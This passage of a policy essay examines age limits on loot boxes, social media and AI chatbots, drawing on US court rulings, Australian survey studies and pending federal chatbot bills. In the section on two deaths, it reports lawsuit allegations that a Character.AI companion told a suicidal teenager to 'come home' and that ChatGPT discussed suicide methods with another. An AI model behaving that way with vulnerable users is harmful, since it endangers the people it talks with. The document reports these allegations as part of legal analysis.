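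### Whether a loot box is a bet

A loot box is a package of random virtual items that a player buys inside a video game. Players may hope for a star footballer or a rare weapon, but they usually get something common. Children can buy loot boxes in many games with low age ratings, so the dispute is about whether the gambling age should apply to a product that works like gambling. Critics have since made a similar comparison with some features of chatbots.

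The law usually defines gambling as involving a stake, chance and a prize worth money. Loot boxes plainly have the first two. Games companies say the third is missing, because the player always receives something, as a child does from a packet of football stickers, and generally cannot sell it within the game. The British Gambling Commission has taken a similar view of items that players cannot exchange for money. Critics reply that people sell some items on outside websites, and that a rare item is valuable to a player even if nobody will buy it.

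The legal test of whether a prize can be cashed in helps decide who needs a gambling licence, but it fits the worry about children badly. The fear is that a boy will spend £100 in an evening because the next box might contain what he wants. If he cannot sell his prizes, he has no chance of winning the money back. Football stickers share some of these features, but he has to go to a shop for another packet, while he can buy a hundred boxes in a game without leaving home.

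Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed more than 7,000 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Later studies have repeatedly found such a link. Loot boxes may lead people into gambling, or people who already have a gambling problem may find loot boxes hard to resist. Either would be a reason for concern, but only the first would support an age limit as a way of preventing later addiction. The British government decided in 2022 not to extend gambling law to loot boxes. Instead, it asked the industry to voluntarily stop under-18s from buying them without a parent's approval.

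### Belgium's ban and the newer rules

Belgium went much further. Its legal definition of gambling does not require a prize to be worth money, and in 2018 its gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal without a licence and threatened companies with prosecution. The ban covered adults as well as children. Some large publishers complied by removing loot boxes or withdrawing games from the country.

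In *Breaking Ban*, the legal researcher Leon Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. An earlier count in Britain, which had no ban, had found 77. Xiao concluded that the authorities were not enforcing the law and that the ban might do harm by falsely reassuring parents and leaving the market to companies that ignored it.

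The count is strong evidence that a threat of prosecution achieves little by itself, though it does not show that the ban had no effect. Xiao measured how many popular games contained loot boxes, not how much Belgian children spent on them, and the withdrawn games could no longer appear in his sample. American tobacco laws also achieved little before the states began inspecting shops. Games are harder to inspect than shops because the sellers may be abroad and new games appear constantly. However, most mobile games reach players through two app stores, which could refuse to carry those that break the law.

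Australia and Brazil have since tied their rules to age. In Australia, games classified since September 2024 must carry at least an M rating if they contain paid loot boxes. The rating advises that a game is unsuitable for children under 15, but parents may ignore it. Games that simulate gambling, such as casino games, must carry an R18+ rating, which legally restricts them to adults. Australia therefore treats a simulated slot machine with no payouts more strictly than a loot box bought with real money.

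Brazil's 2025 law on protecting children online, which took effect in March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. A company that wants to keep its young players must therefore offer them a game without loot boxes. Parents can still decide whether their children play the game, but they cannot approve the loot boxes. A company could instead declare its game adults-only and keep selling loot boxes, but the rule would then protect children only if the company could tell how old its players were.

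## Age limits on speech in the courts, 2011 to 2026

American courts treat video games as speech, which the First Amendment protects, so states have less power to restrict children's access to games than to cigarettes, alcohol or gambling. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is also speech. If it is, a state cannot restrict minors' use of chatbots simply by copying its tobacco law.

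Courts judge tobacco and drinking ages by the rational-basis test, under which a law stands if legislators could reasonably have believed that it would serve a legitimate purpose, even if the evidence is disputed. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that its law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies to content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message. The state must then prove that its purpose is compelling and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, and few laws survive this test.

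The test a court applies often determines the outcome. An American state could raise its lottery age purely as a precaution, as Britain did, but it could not restrict novels on that basis. Other countries give legislators more freedom to restrict speech. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a government may restrict expression if the restriction has a legal basis and is a proportionate way to protect an interest such as health or morals.

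### Violent games and absent parents

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to under-18s, with fines of up to $1,000. Parents could still buy the games for their children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two.

California wanted the Court to treat violence as it had treated sexual magazines in *Ginsberg*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that violence, unlike obscenity, is protected speech. He pointed out that children have always read violent stories, such as "Hansel and Gretel", in which the children bake their captor in an oven. California also argued that games are more dangerous than books because the player takes part. Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure stories had been deciding the plot since 1969.

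The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between games and harm. The studies it cited found small effects at best, such as children making louder noises just after playing, and cartoons had similar effects.

The state's other defence was that it was helping parents. The Court thought this a legitimate aim, but noted that the industry already rated its games and that shops turned away about four in five under-age buyers of the most violent ones. More importantly, some parents did not mind violent games, and for their children the law enforced only "what the State thinks parents ought to want". On Scalia's view, the state may enforce a decision that a parent has made but may not presume one. It could make a concert promoter turn away a teenager whose parents had told the promoter not to admit him, but it could not keep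 teenagers from hearing or saying things until their parents gave permission.

Leaving parents some discretion usually helps a state defend an age limit. In *Ginsberg*, the Court upheld New York's law partly because parents could still buy the magazines for their children. In *Brown*, however, the Court treated parental discretion as a weakness in California's law, because if the games were as harmful as the state claimed, it made little sense to let a child have them whenever one parent, or even an aunt, approved.

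Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the First Amendment includes no right to speak to minors without their parents' prior consent, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Application of First Amendment to Children*. He reasoned that the Americans who ratified the amendment thought parents had complete authority over their children. Scalia replied that a state could then make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally without a parent's written permission. Under Thomas's theory, nearly any parental consent rule would be constitutional, but the theory does not support a law that restricts minors even when their parents agree.

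Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted against California only because they found its law too vague. States defending chatbot laws are likely to quote Alito's warning against assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as something familiar.

### Proof of age for pornography

Texas requires a commercial website to verify its users' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. A trial judge blocked the law. An appeals court restored the age check but struck down a requirement to display health warnings, because it forced the sites to speak. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the age check by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

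Thomas, now writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may keep it from them by ordinary means, including asking for proof of age. Adults, he said, have a right to see it but not to avoid the age check. He concluded that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports.

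Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought strict scrutiny plainly applied because Texas was burdening adults' speech on the basis of its content, but she said the law might pass even that test. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court had used a stricter test in 2004, when it held that a federal law with a similar purpose was probably unconstitutional.

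How far *Paxton* extends beyond sexual material is disputed. Thomas's reasoning starts from speech that minors have no right to receive, and *Brown*, which the Court did not overrule, confirmed that they may receive most other speech. *Paxton* therefore supports an age check for a chatbot that writes pornography, but gives much less support to a law that makes a 15-year-old prove her age before asking about the French Revolution. The decision does weaken one common objection to online age limits, that asking adults for identification burdens them too much.

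### Parental consent for social media accounts

Many states have since passed laws on minors' social media accounts, and federal trial judges have blocked most of those they have reviewed. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed to more. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that the judge who blocked the law considered it content-based because it exempted news, sports and shopping sites. Such exemptions, which legislators often add to make a law more moderate, can lead courts to apply strict scrutiny.

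Ohio has had more success with a law that requires a parent's verified consent before a child under 16 opens a social media account. Penalties can reach $10,000 a day. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, challenged the law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let it stand by two votes to one.

Only Judge Eric Clay held that the law passes strict scrutiny. In his view, Ohio was trying to reduce the harm from prolonged, unsupervised use, not to restrict any subject. He also thought Ohio had better evidence than California had in *Brown*. The Ohio record included a study of Facebook's spread from one college to another, in which depression rose by 9% and anxiety by 12% over their earlier levels. The study is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but college students are older than the children the law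 covers.

Clay also reasoned that Ohio's consent rule had a different purpose. California had guessed that parents would disapprove of violent games, but Ohio was not guessing at anyone's values, because a parent's involvement would itself make social media safer. Judge Kevin Ritz objected in dissent that a parent has to consent only once, after which the child can use the site unsupervised. Consenting once seems unlikely to stop a child from scrolling until two in the morning, although the parent at least learns that the account exists.

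Judge Alice Batchelder cast the deciding vote without ruling on whether the law violated free speech. She held that NetChoice had not shown how the law would apply across all the sites it covers, which a challenger must do to have an entire law struck down. The decision is therefore less useful to other states than the result suggests.

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert children's rights, because its members profit from the habits that Ohio considers dangerous. But Ritz pointed out that in 1976 the Supreme Court let an alcohol vendor challenge a drinking age on behalf of young male customers, even though the vendor wanted to sell to them. Excluding the companies would also leave few challengers, since hardly any 14-year-old can afford a constitutional lawsuit. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026)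 calls the ruling on this point an outlier and objects that Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" where *Brown* required direct causation.

The Supreme Court has let two states enforce parental consent laws while lawsuits continue. In August 2025 it refused to block Mississippi's law on social media accounts, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that enforcing the law would probably violate the First Amendment. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) describes a similar order in July 2026. The Texas law requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps, which presumably include chatbots. A trial judge had blocked the law, comparing it, according to The Texas Tribune, to one requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door.

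The Court gave no reasons for either order, so the orders are weak evidence of how it would finally rule. It may soon have to decide, because in October 2026 NetChoice previewed a petition asking it to review the Ohio decision, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

### Feeds, warnings and tools for parents

Laws that change the product without keeping minors out have had mixed results in court. In August 2026 a judge declined to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. The judge regarded such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Arkansas's broader law banned any feature that a platform knows can have harmful effects. A judge blocked it because it prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win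 for Tech*, 2025).

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a court also stopped Colorado from making platforms tell minors about the health effects of using them, though health warnings are routine on cigarette packets.

In Nebraska, a judge blocked a social media law's age checks and parental consent rule but let the state require a dashboard on which parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The dashboard fits Scalia's distinction well because it helps parents who want to supervise their children and requires nothing of those who don't. It may still intrude on the child and on friends who write to her. NetChoice has appealed.

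### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The leading decision on chatbots came in a private lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother blamed an AI companion for her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred most of her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

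She left the question open, and her order does not bind other courts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that chatbots are interactive services with only weak free speech protection. He thinks the Supreme Court is moving from a broad view of free speech towards one the founding generation could have conceived, and cites *Paxton* as an example. The claim that a chatbot differs from a book has some merit, because a model composes each reply for one user, and nobody at the company chooses the words or reads them first. If free speech protects people's choices about what to say, it is unclear whose choice a particular reply expresses.

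But interactivity alone was not enough for the courts to uphold California's law on games. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide which answers AI may give. Defenders of minors' rights can also appeal to the listener's right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, although the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. If the recipient's right is enough, it does not matter whether a chatbot has rights. FIRE, a free-speech group, adds that state chatbot bills repeat the social media measures that courts have already blocked.

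The civil-liberties argument is more convincing about what a chatbot tells its users. A law that stopped a chatbot from explaining contraception to a 16-year-old would restrict what she may learn, however the chatbot generated the explanation. Thayer's view is more plausible about how the product behaves, such as a companion app messaging a lonely boy at midnight to bring him back. Judge Conway drew a similar line when she let claims about an app's design proceed but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

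By early December 2026, apparently no court had ruled on a law restricting minors' use of chatbots. The closest 2026 ruling concerned Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people, which Elon Musk's xAI challenged days before it took effect. A judge ruled against xAI in September because, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a company that waits almost three months to sue cannot call its loss of free speech irreparable. The ruling did not decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Another federal court is considering that question in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's argument that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to escape responsibility for ChatGPT's alleged help to the gunman.

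### The easiest and hardest rules to defend

If courts decide that chatbot output is not speech, states could restrict minors' access to it almost as freely as they restrict minors' access to alcohol. If courts decide that it is speech, whether states can restrict access depends largely on the kind of rule.

An age check for chatbots that produce sexual material is the legally safest rule, because *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* both support it. Optional parental controls are also fairly safe. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine is probably fairly safe too, since that is a plain fact, whereas Colorado made companies repeat contested health claims in its notices. A design duty is more likely to survive in court if it names a particular feature, such as late-night notifications, than if it forbids whatever might be harmful.

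Whether a parental consent rule for all chatbots survives would depend on whether the Supreme Court follows Clay or Ritz. A ban on AI companions for minors, regardless of parental consent, would avoid Ritz's objection that a signature does not make a dangerous product safe. But the state would have to prove that no less restrictive rule would work, and parents who approve of the product could also claim that the ban violated their own constitutional rights. If the law defined a companion by its affectionate or personal conversation, it would also be content-based. A ban on minors using general-purpose chatbots would be the hardest to defend, because it would also block uses unrelated to the harm it targets, such as getting help with algebra or asking about the news.

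## First results of age limits online, 2023 to 2026

A shopkeeper can ask a customer who looks young for identification, but a website has only what a visitor types or uploads. Online age limits therefore depend on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age. For years most services asked only for a date of birth, which a child could falsify. Governments began to demand more in 2023. Researchers have since studied American age checks for pornography and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Much less is known about the chatbot company Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chat with minors.

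### How a website estimates age

A document check is the most certain way to check a user's age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and usually her face, to show that the document is hers. Face estimation software guesses an age from a photograph or short video without needing to identify the person. A company can also infer age from behaviour, such as what a user watches and how old her friends seem to be. A phone or app store can establish the owner's age once and pass it on to every app, but on a shared family tablet, apps may receive a parent's age when a child is using it.

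Face estimation is popular because it is quick, but it is unreliable near the age limit. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, the lowest average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025 that in a government-funded trial, face scans of school students came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. If half of the larger errors were overestimates, seven or eight in every hundred children aged fourteen and a half would pass a check set at 16. A company can admit only people whose faces are estimated at 19 or older, but it will then turn away many 16- and 17-year-olds, who may have no document to prove their age.

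More children get through age checks when they can retry them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, criticised platforms in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) for letting under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. If a face scan wrongly passed a child 10% of the time and each attempt were independent, 41% of children would pass within five attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because software tends to make the same mistake about the same face.

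Adults bear much of the burden of age checks, since a site has to check everyone to find the minors. A document check can link a person's name to what she reads or watches, and someone may steal the records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor had exposed identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *Appendix* on age verification, fewer than 20% of consumers are willing to comply with a check. The coalition represents the pornography industry and brought the *Paxton* case, so it has an interest in reporting a low number.

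### Age checks on pornography

By 2026, 25 American states had passed laws like the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded in most of those states by blocking all users, including adults. Its two largest competitors ignored the laws.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to study the first 18 states with such laws. It compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states chosen to match that state's earlier trend. Three months after a law passed, searches had fallen by 51% for the main site that complied and risen by 48.1% for the main site that did not. People also looked for ways round the checks. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location,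 rose by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

Searches are a poor measure of use. Google also places users by their internet address, so someone in Texas who hides her location may count as a searcher in another state, which exaggerates the fall. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems by following the browsing of about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to install tracking software. Their difference-in-differences analysis shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading pornography sites:

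| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| No longer spent on pornography sites | 10 |

Only half of this time was spent on sites that restricted access, and time on those sites fell by a fifth. Many American tobacco sales laws failed in a similar way, because teenagers could go to the shops that still sold to them. Online, finding another seller takes only a search, and that seller may be in another country.

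The tracked users were all adults, although the laws exist to protect minors. Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds, who also found ways round the restrictions, is a useful guide to that of teenagers. That seems reasonable for a 17-year-old determined to see pornography, but less so for a ten-year-old who comes across it by accident and would not look for a VPN. The results also mostly show what happens when a site blocks everyone, rather than when it checks ages and lets adults through. None of these studies measured harm, and the laws could increase it. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) warns that minors who move to sites that ignore the law may find more extreme material there.

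Ford also tried to weigh the benefit to minors against the burden on adults. He calculated that if the two count equally, a law must deter minors more than 25 times as much as adults to be worthwhile, and he thinks the real ratio is far lower. His result depends heavily on that equal weighting, and the majority in *Paxton* regarded the burden on adults as only incidental.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

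Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, applied the law to ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The law resembles a ban on sales to minors because it does not punish children or parents. But a parent who can legally buy beer for a child under 16 cannot consent to an Instagram account for that child. Under-16s may still watch whatever a platform shows without an account. The government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

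Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 310,000 others by early March. These counts are a poor measure of how the ban affected children, because many children have several accounts, some of which they no longer use. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, reports the results of surveying the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again about three months after it began.

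The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 13% of the children had given up or lost all their accounts. Most of them kept using the platforms without an account, and only 3% of the whole sample, about 24 children, had stopped altogether. The study had no comparison group, and children tend to use social media more as they grow older, so the ban's effect may have been slightly larger than these declines.

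A separate survey of 898 parents had more favorable results, with children's account ownership falling from 49.7% to 31.3%. It included children as young as eight and relied on parents' memories of the period before the ban. Some parents may also not have known about their children's accounts. In the main survey, the share of young users whose parents were unaware of their use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

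Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. The share using social media every day fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives

(69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points.

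That would be a large effect, but the groups were small. The main analysis, a regression discontinuity at 16, found no clear break in daily use or time spent. This is weak evidence that the ban did nothing. Barnes and colleagues planned their sample to detect a jump of 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. The method may also suit social media poorly, because people just under and just over 16 are often in the same class. If the younger ones leave a platform, the older ones have less reason to use it.

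### Friends who stay online

Leaving a platform is hard for a teenager whose friends remain. In *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months and about 5% two months later. On average, teenagers said they would leave if two-thirds of their peers did. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, 45% thought those who left were less popular, and 4% thought they were more popular.

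The surveys may partly account for the sharp fall in compliance. The share of respondents who had used a banned platform in the past week rose from 64% in April to 92% in June. The April figure looks low, since Barnes and colleagues found more than 85% of under-16s using these platforms at about the same time. But compliance also fell sharply among 93 teenagers who answered both surveys, so changes in the sample cannot fully explain the fall.

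Later surveys also found little change. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024. The Queenslander's *'I went from 15 to 53'* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the 12- to 17-year-olds in a survey by researcher Hannah Jarman had noticed no change in their use. That figure overstates the ban's failure because the ban never applied to the 16- and 17-year-olds.

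### A weak policy or weak enforcement

Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason for still having an account was that it already listed the child as 16 or over, and 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba argues that such poor implementation makes the policy itself hard to judge. DiFranza made a similar point about tobacco laws that left some shops selling to minors.

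Yet America's drinking age seems to have reduced deaths even when many shops sold alcohol without asking for identification. Lax checks probably weaken an age limit more online than in a shop, perhaps because a teenager who fools a shop assistant gets one bottle and has to try again next week, while one who gets past an online age check may keep the account for years.

Enforcement has been slow, because eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take steps that were reasonable given their cost and effectiveness. It imposed its first fine on 9 December 2026, a day before the ban's anniversary. TikTok was to pay A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents, whereas the maximum penalty for breaking the age rule is A$109.2 million, according to The Queenslander. Parliament had by then passed a design duty that, from November 2027, will require online services to shield children from certain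 harmful content and let users turn off personalised feeds.

### Wellbeing and parents

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing did not change in the three months that eSafety studied. A change was unlikely because so few children were off the platforms. Nobody yet knows whether the ban will reduce harm, and even strict enforcement might bring only a modest improvement on average. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

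The surveys found some signs of substitution. The share of children who used messaging services every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming became slightly more frequent. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. The first survey took place around the end of the school year and the second during term, which may explain some of the extra messaging.

About two-thirds of parents supported the ban before it began and three months later. One parent who had already refused her child social media said that the law "made saying no so much easier". For such families the ban works as a sale ban does. Other parents disagreed with the law or gave in. Among children who still had accounts, 10.9% said a parent had helped them get round the restrictions. The ban may also have weakened supervision. Fewer parents knew what their children were doing, perhaps because a child who has to hide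 an account cannot easily ask a parent about a frightening message. This explanation is only a guess, but a consent rule might avoid the problem.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the allowance. Minors could still use other features, and the company introduced "Stories", a kind of guided interactive fiction, to replace open-ended chat. To find minors who had lied about their age, it used its own software to infer age from behaviour, along with checks by outside firms. The company acted under pressure from lawsuits such as *Garcia*, and parents could not consent to their children continuing to use open-ended chat.

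Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up little of its audience. That estimate could not reliably include minors who had passed as adults, the users an age limit is most likely to miss. The company does not seem to have published how many minors it found, and apparently no independent study has traced where they went.

Tech Policy Press warned before the announcement that restrictions could push children towards foreign chatbots or models that run on their own computers, which may have fewer safeguards. Switching chatbots is easier than switching social media platforms in one respect, because teenagers don't have to persuade friends to join them, but they may be less willing to move if they are attached to a particular character. The Australian survey cannot show whether children switched from one chatbot to another, because it covered AI chatbots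 as a group. A child who left Character.AI and spent the same time on another companion would appear in the results as no change.

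## Laws and bills restricting minors' use of chatbots, 2024 to 2026

The lawsuits that led Character.AI to close its chats to minors also prompted legislators to act. By August 2026, American state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). Some would bar minors from certain chatbots, some would let parents decide, and others would only change how chatbots behave with minors.

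### Two deaths and two kinds of chatbot

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after spending several hours a day with a chatbot on Character.AI. In his last conversation with the chatbot, it told him to "come home", according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after using ChatGPT obsessively. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They say the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him.

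OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing among other things that Adam had broken its terms of use. Those terms already required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the company did not check whether parents had consented.

A suicide can have many causes, and two lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to one. The cases also involved different kinds of products, which has complicated lawmaking. Sewell used Character.AI, which offered characters to befriend, while Adam used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many teenagers use for homework. A law limited to apps sold as companions would have covered only Sewell's chatbot.

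In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Bereaved parents also watched the Senate committee votes in April and August 2026.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing, with support from both parties. The first version would have required everyone to open an account and prove their age before using almost any chatbot, and companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. After the age check, minors could have used ordinary chatbots but not AI companions.

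On 30 April 2026 the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version of the *GUARD Act* (2026) by 22 votes to none. The text reported in May would require accounts and age checks only for AI companions. All chatbots would still have to tell users of any age that they are not human, and none could pose as a licensed professional. Companies could check age through an identity document, a credit card, a phone's operating system or an app store. The digital-rights group EFF objects that these methods still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans have no current government identification.

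The bill forbids companies to let a minor use an AI companion, even if a parent agrees. It punishes only companies, so it is closer to a sale ban than to a supply ban. A father who lets his daughter use his account would commit no offence, but he could not get her an account of her own.

News reports differ on the penalties because the committee changed them. The Record gave the maximum as $100,000, the figure in the October 2025 text. The committee's version raises it to $250,000 for each violation of the ban or of the rules on age checks and disclosure. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, a company that let in 100 minors could owe up to $25 million.

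The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. It would be a crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it solicits, induces or coerces them to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others. These provisions cover every chatbot that can talk about a range of subjects, so they could apply to a case like Adam Raine's even if ChatGPT did not count as a companion. The first text would also have punished a company whose chatbot merely posed a risk of soliciting minors for sexual conduct.

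### Bills that let parents decide

The CHATBOT Act would give parents much more say. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2026 with one other Republican and two Democrats. According to the sponsors' summary (Senate Commerce Committee, *CHATBOT Act*), a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account", which would let parents monitor the child's conversations, limit time and the chatbot's memory, and turn off notifications and rewards. All these safeguards would start at the strictest setting.

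A teenager could have a separate account with a parent's consent, but its safeguards would stay at the strictest setting unless it was linked to a family account, which would let the parent relax them. A 16-year-old who wanted a chatbot with a longer memory would therefore have a reason to accept supervision.

The CHATBOT Act is milder than the GUARD Act but covers more kinds of chatbot. A teenager would need a parent's consent even to use one that helps with algebra. The text put before the U.S. Congress in April would also make companies close existing accounts if they know that the teenagers who hold them lack consent. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill is vague about how a company should verify that an adult is the child's parent. Californian tobacconists had the same problem with parents' written orders before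 1911.

Parental consent rules can also apply only to companion chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025), introduced a month before the GUARD Act, would have let minors use a companion chatbot with a parent's consent, through an account linked to the verified parent's account. Its sponsor, Jon Husted, introduced another bill with Andy Kim in July 2026. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic conversations with children. Senators worried about companion chatbots have thus disagreed on whether parents may let their children use them.

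### The House package and the Senate's August bills

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its design rules for chatbots would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not a person, refer those who mention suicide to crisis services, and advise a break after three hours of continuous use. Companies would also need policies to deal with sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. Minors could still use any chatbot, and the chatbot provisions would not require a parent's consent.

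These duties apply when a company knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. A court would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The package would allow stricter state laws, so New York's could remain in force. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) expected senators to reconsider whether to allow stricter state laws. Several senators also objected that the House had dropped a general duty of care for online platforms.

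On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills of its own by voice vote (*Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). One was the CHATBOT Act, and another would require a study of toys that contain AI. A third, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), sponsored by the Democrat Ed Markey, is unusually detailed about design. As introduced in March, it would have barred chatbots from sending minors notifications, rewarding them for frequent use, starting conversations or displaying the bubbles that suggest somebody is typing. It would also have barred chatbots from using what a minor had told them in an earlier session.

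Senators disagreed over whether parents should be able to extend the limit on a chatbot's memory. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Cruz wanted to give parents this choice, since a longer memory would make a chatbot more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Both concerns were reasonable, because a chatbot that remembers a child's language mistakes can also remember personal details, such as that the child is lonely. The committee also removed individuals' right to sue under the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), so families would have to rely on officials to enforce it.

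By early December 2026 Congress had apparently enacted none of these bills. In mid-November some senators hoped to pass online safety measures in the annual defence bill, but the measure they had attached concerned lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, as Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

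### California signs one bill and vetoes another

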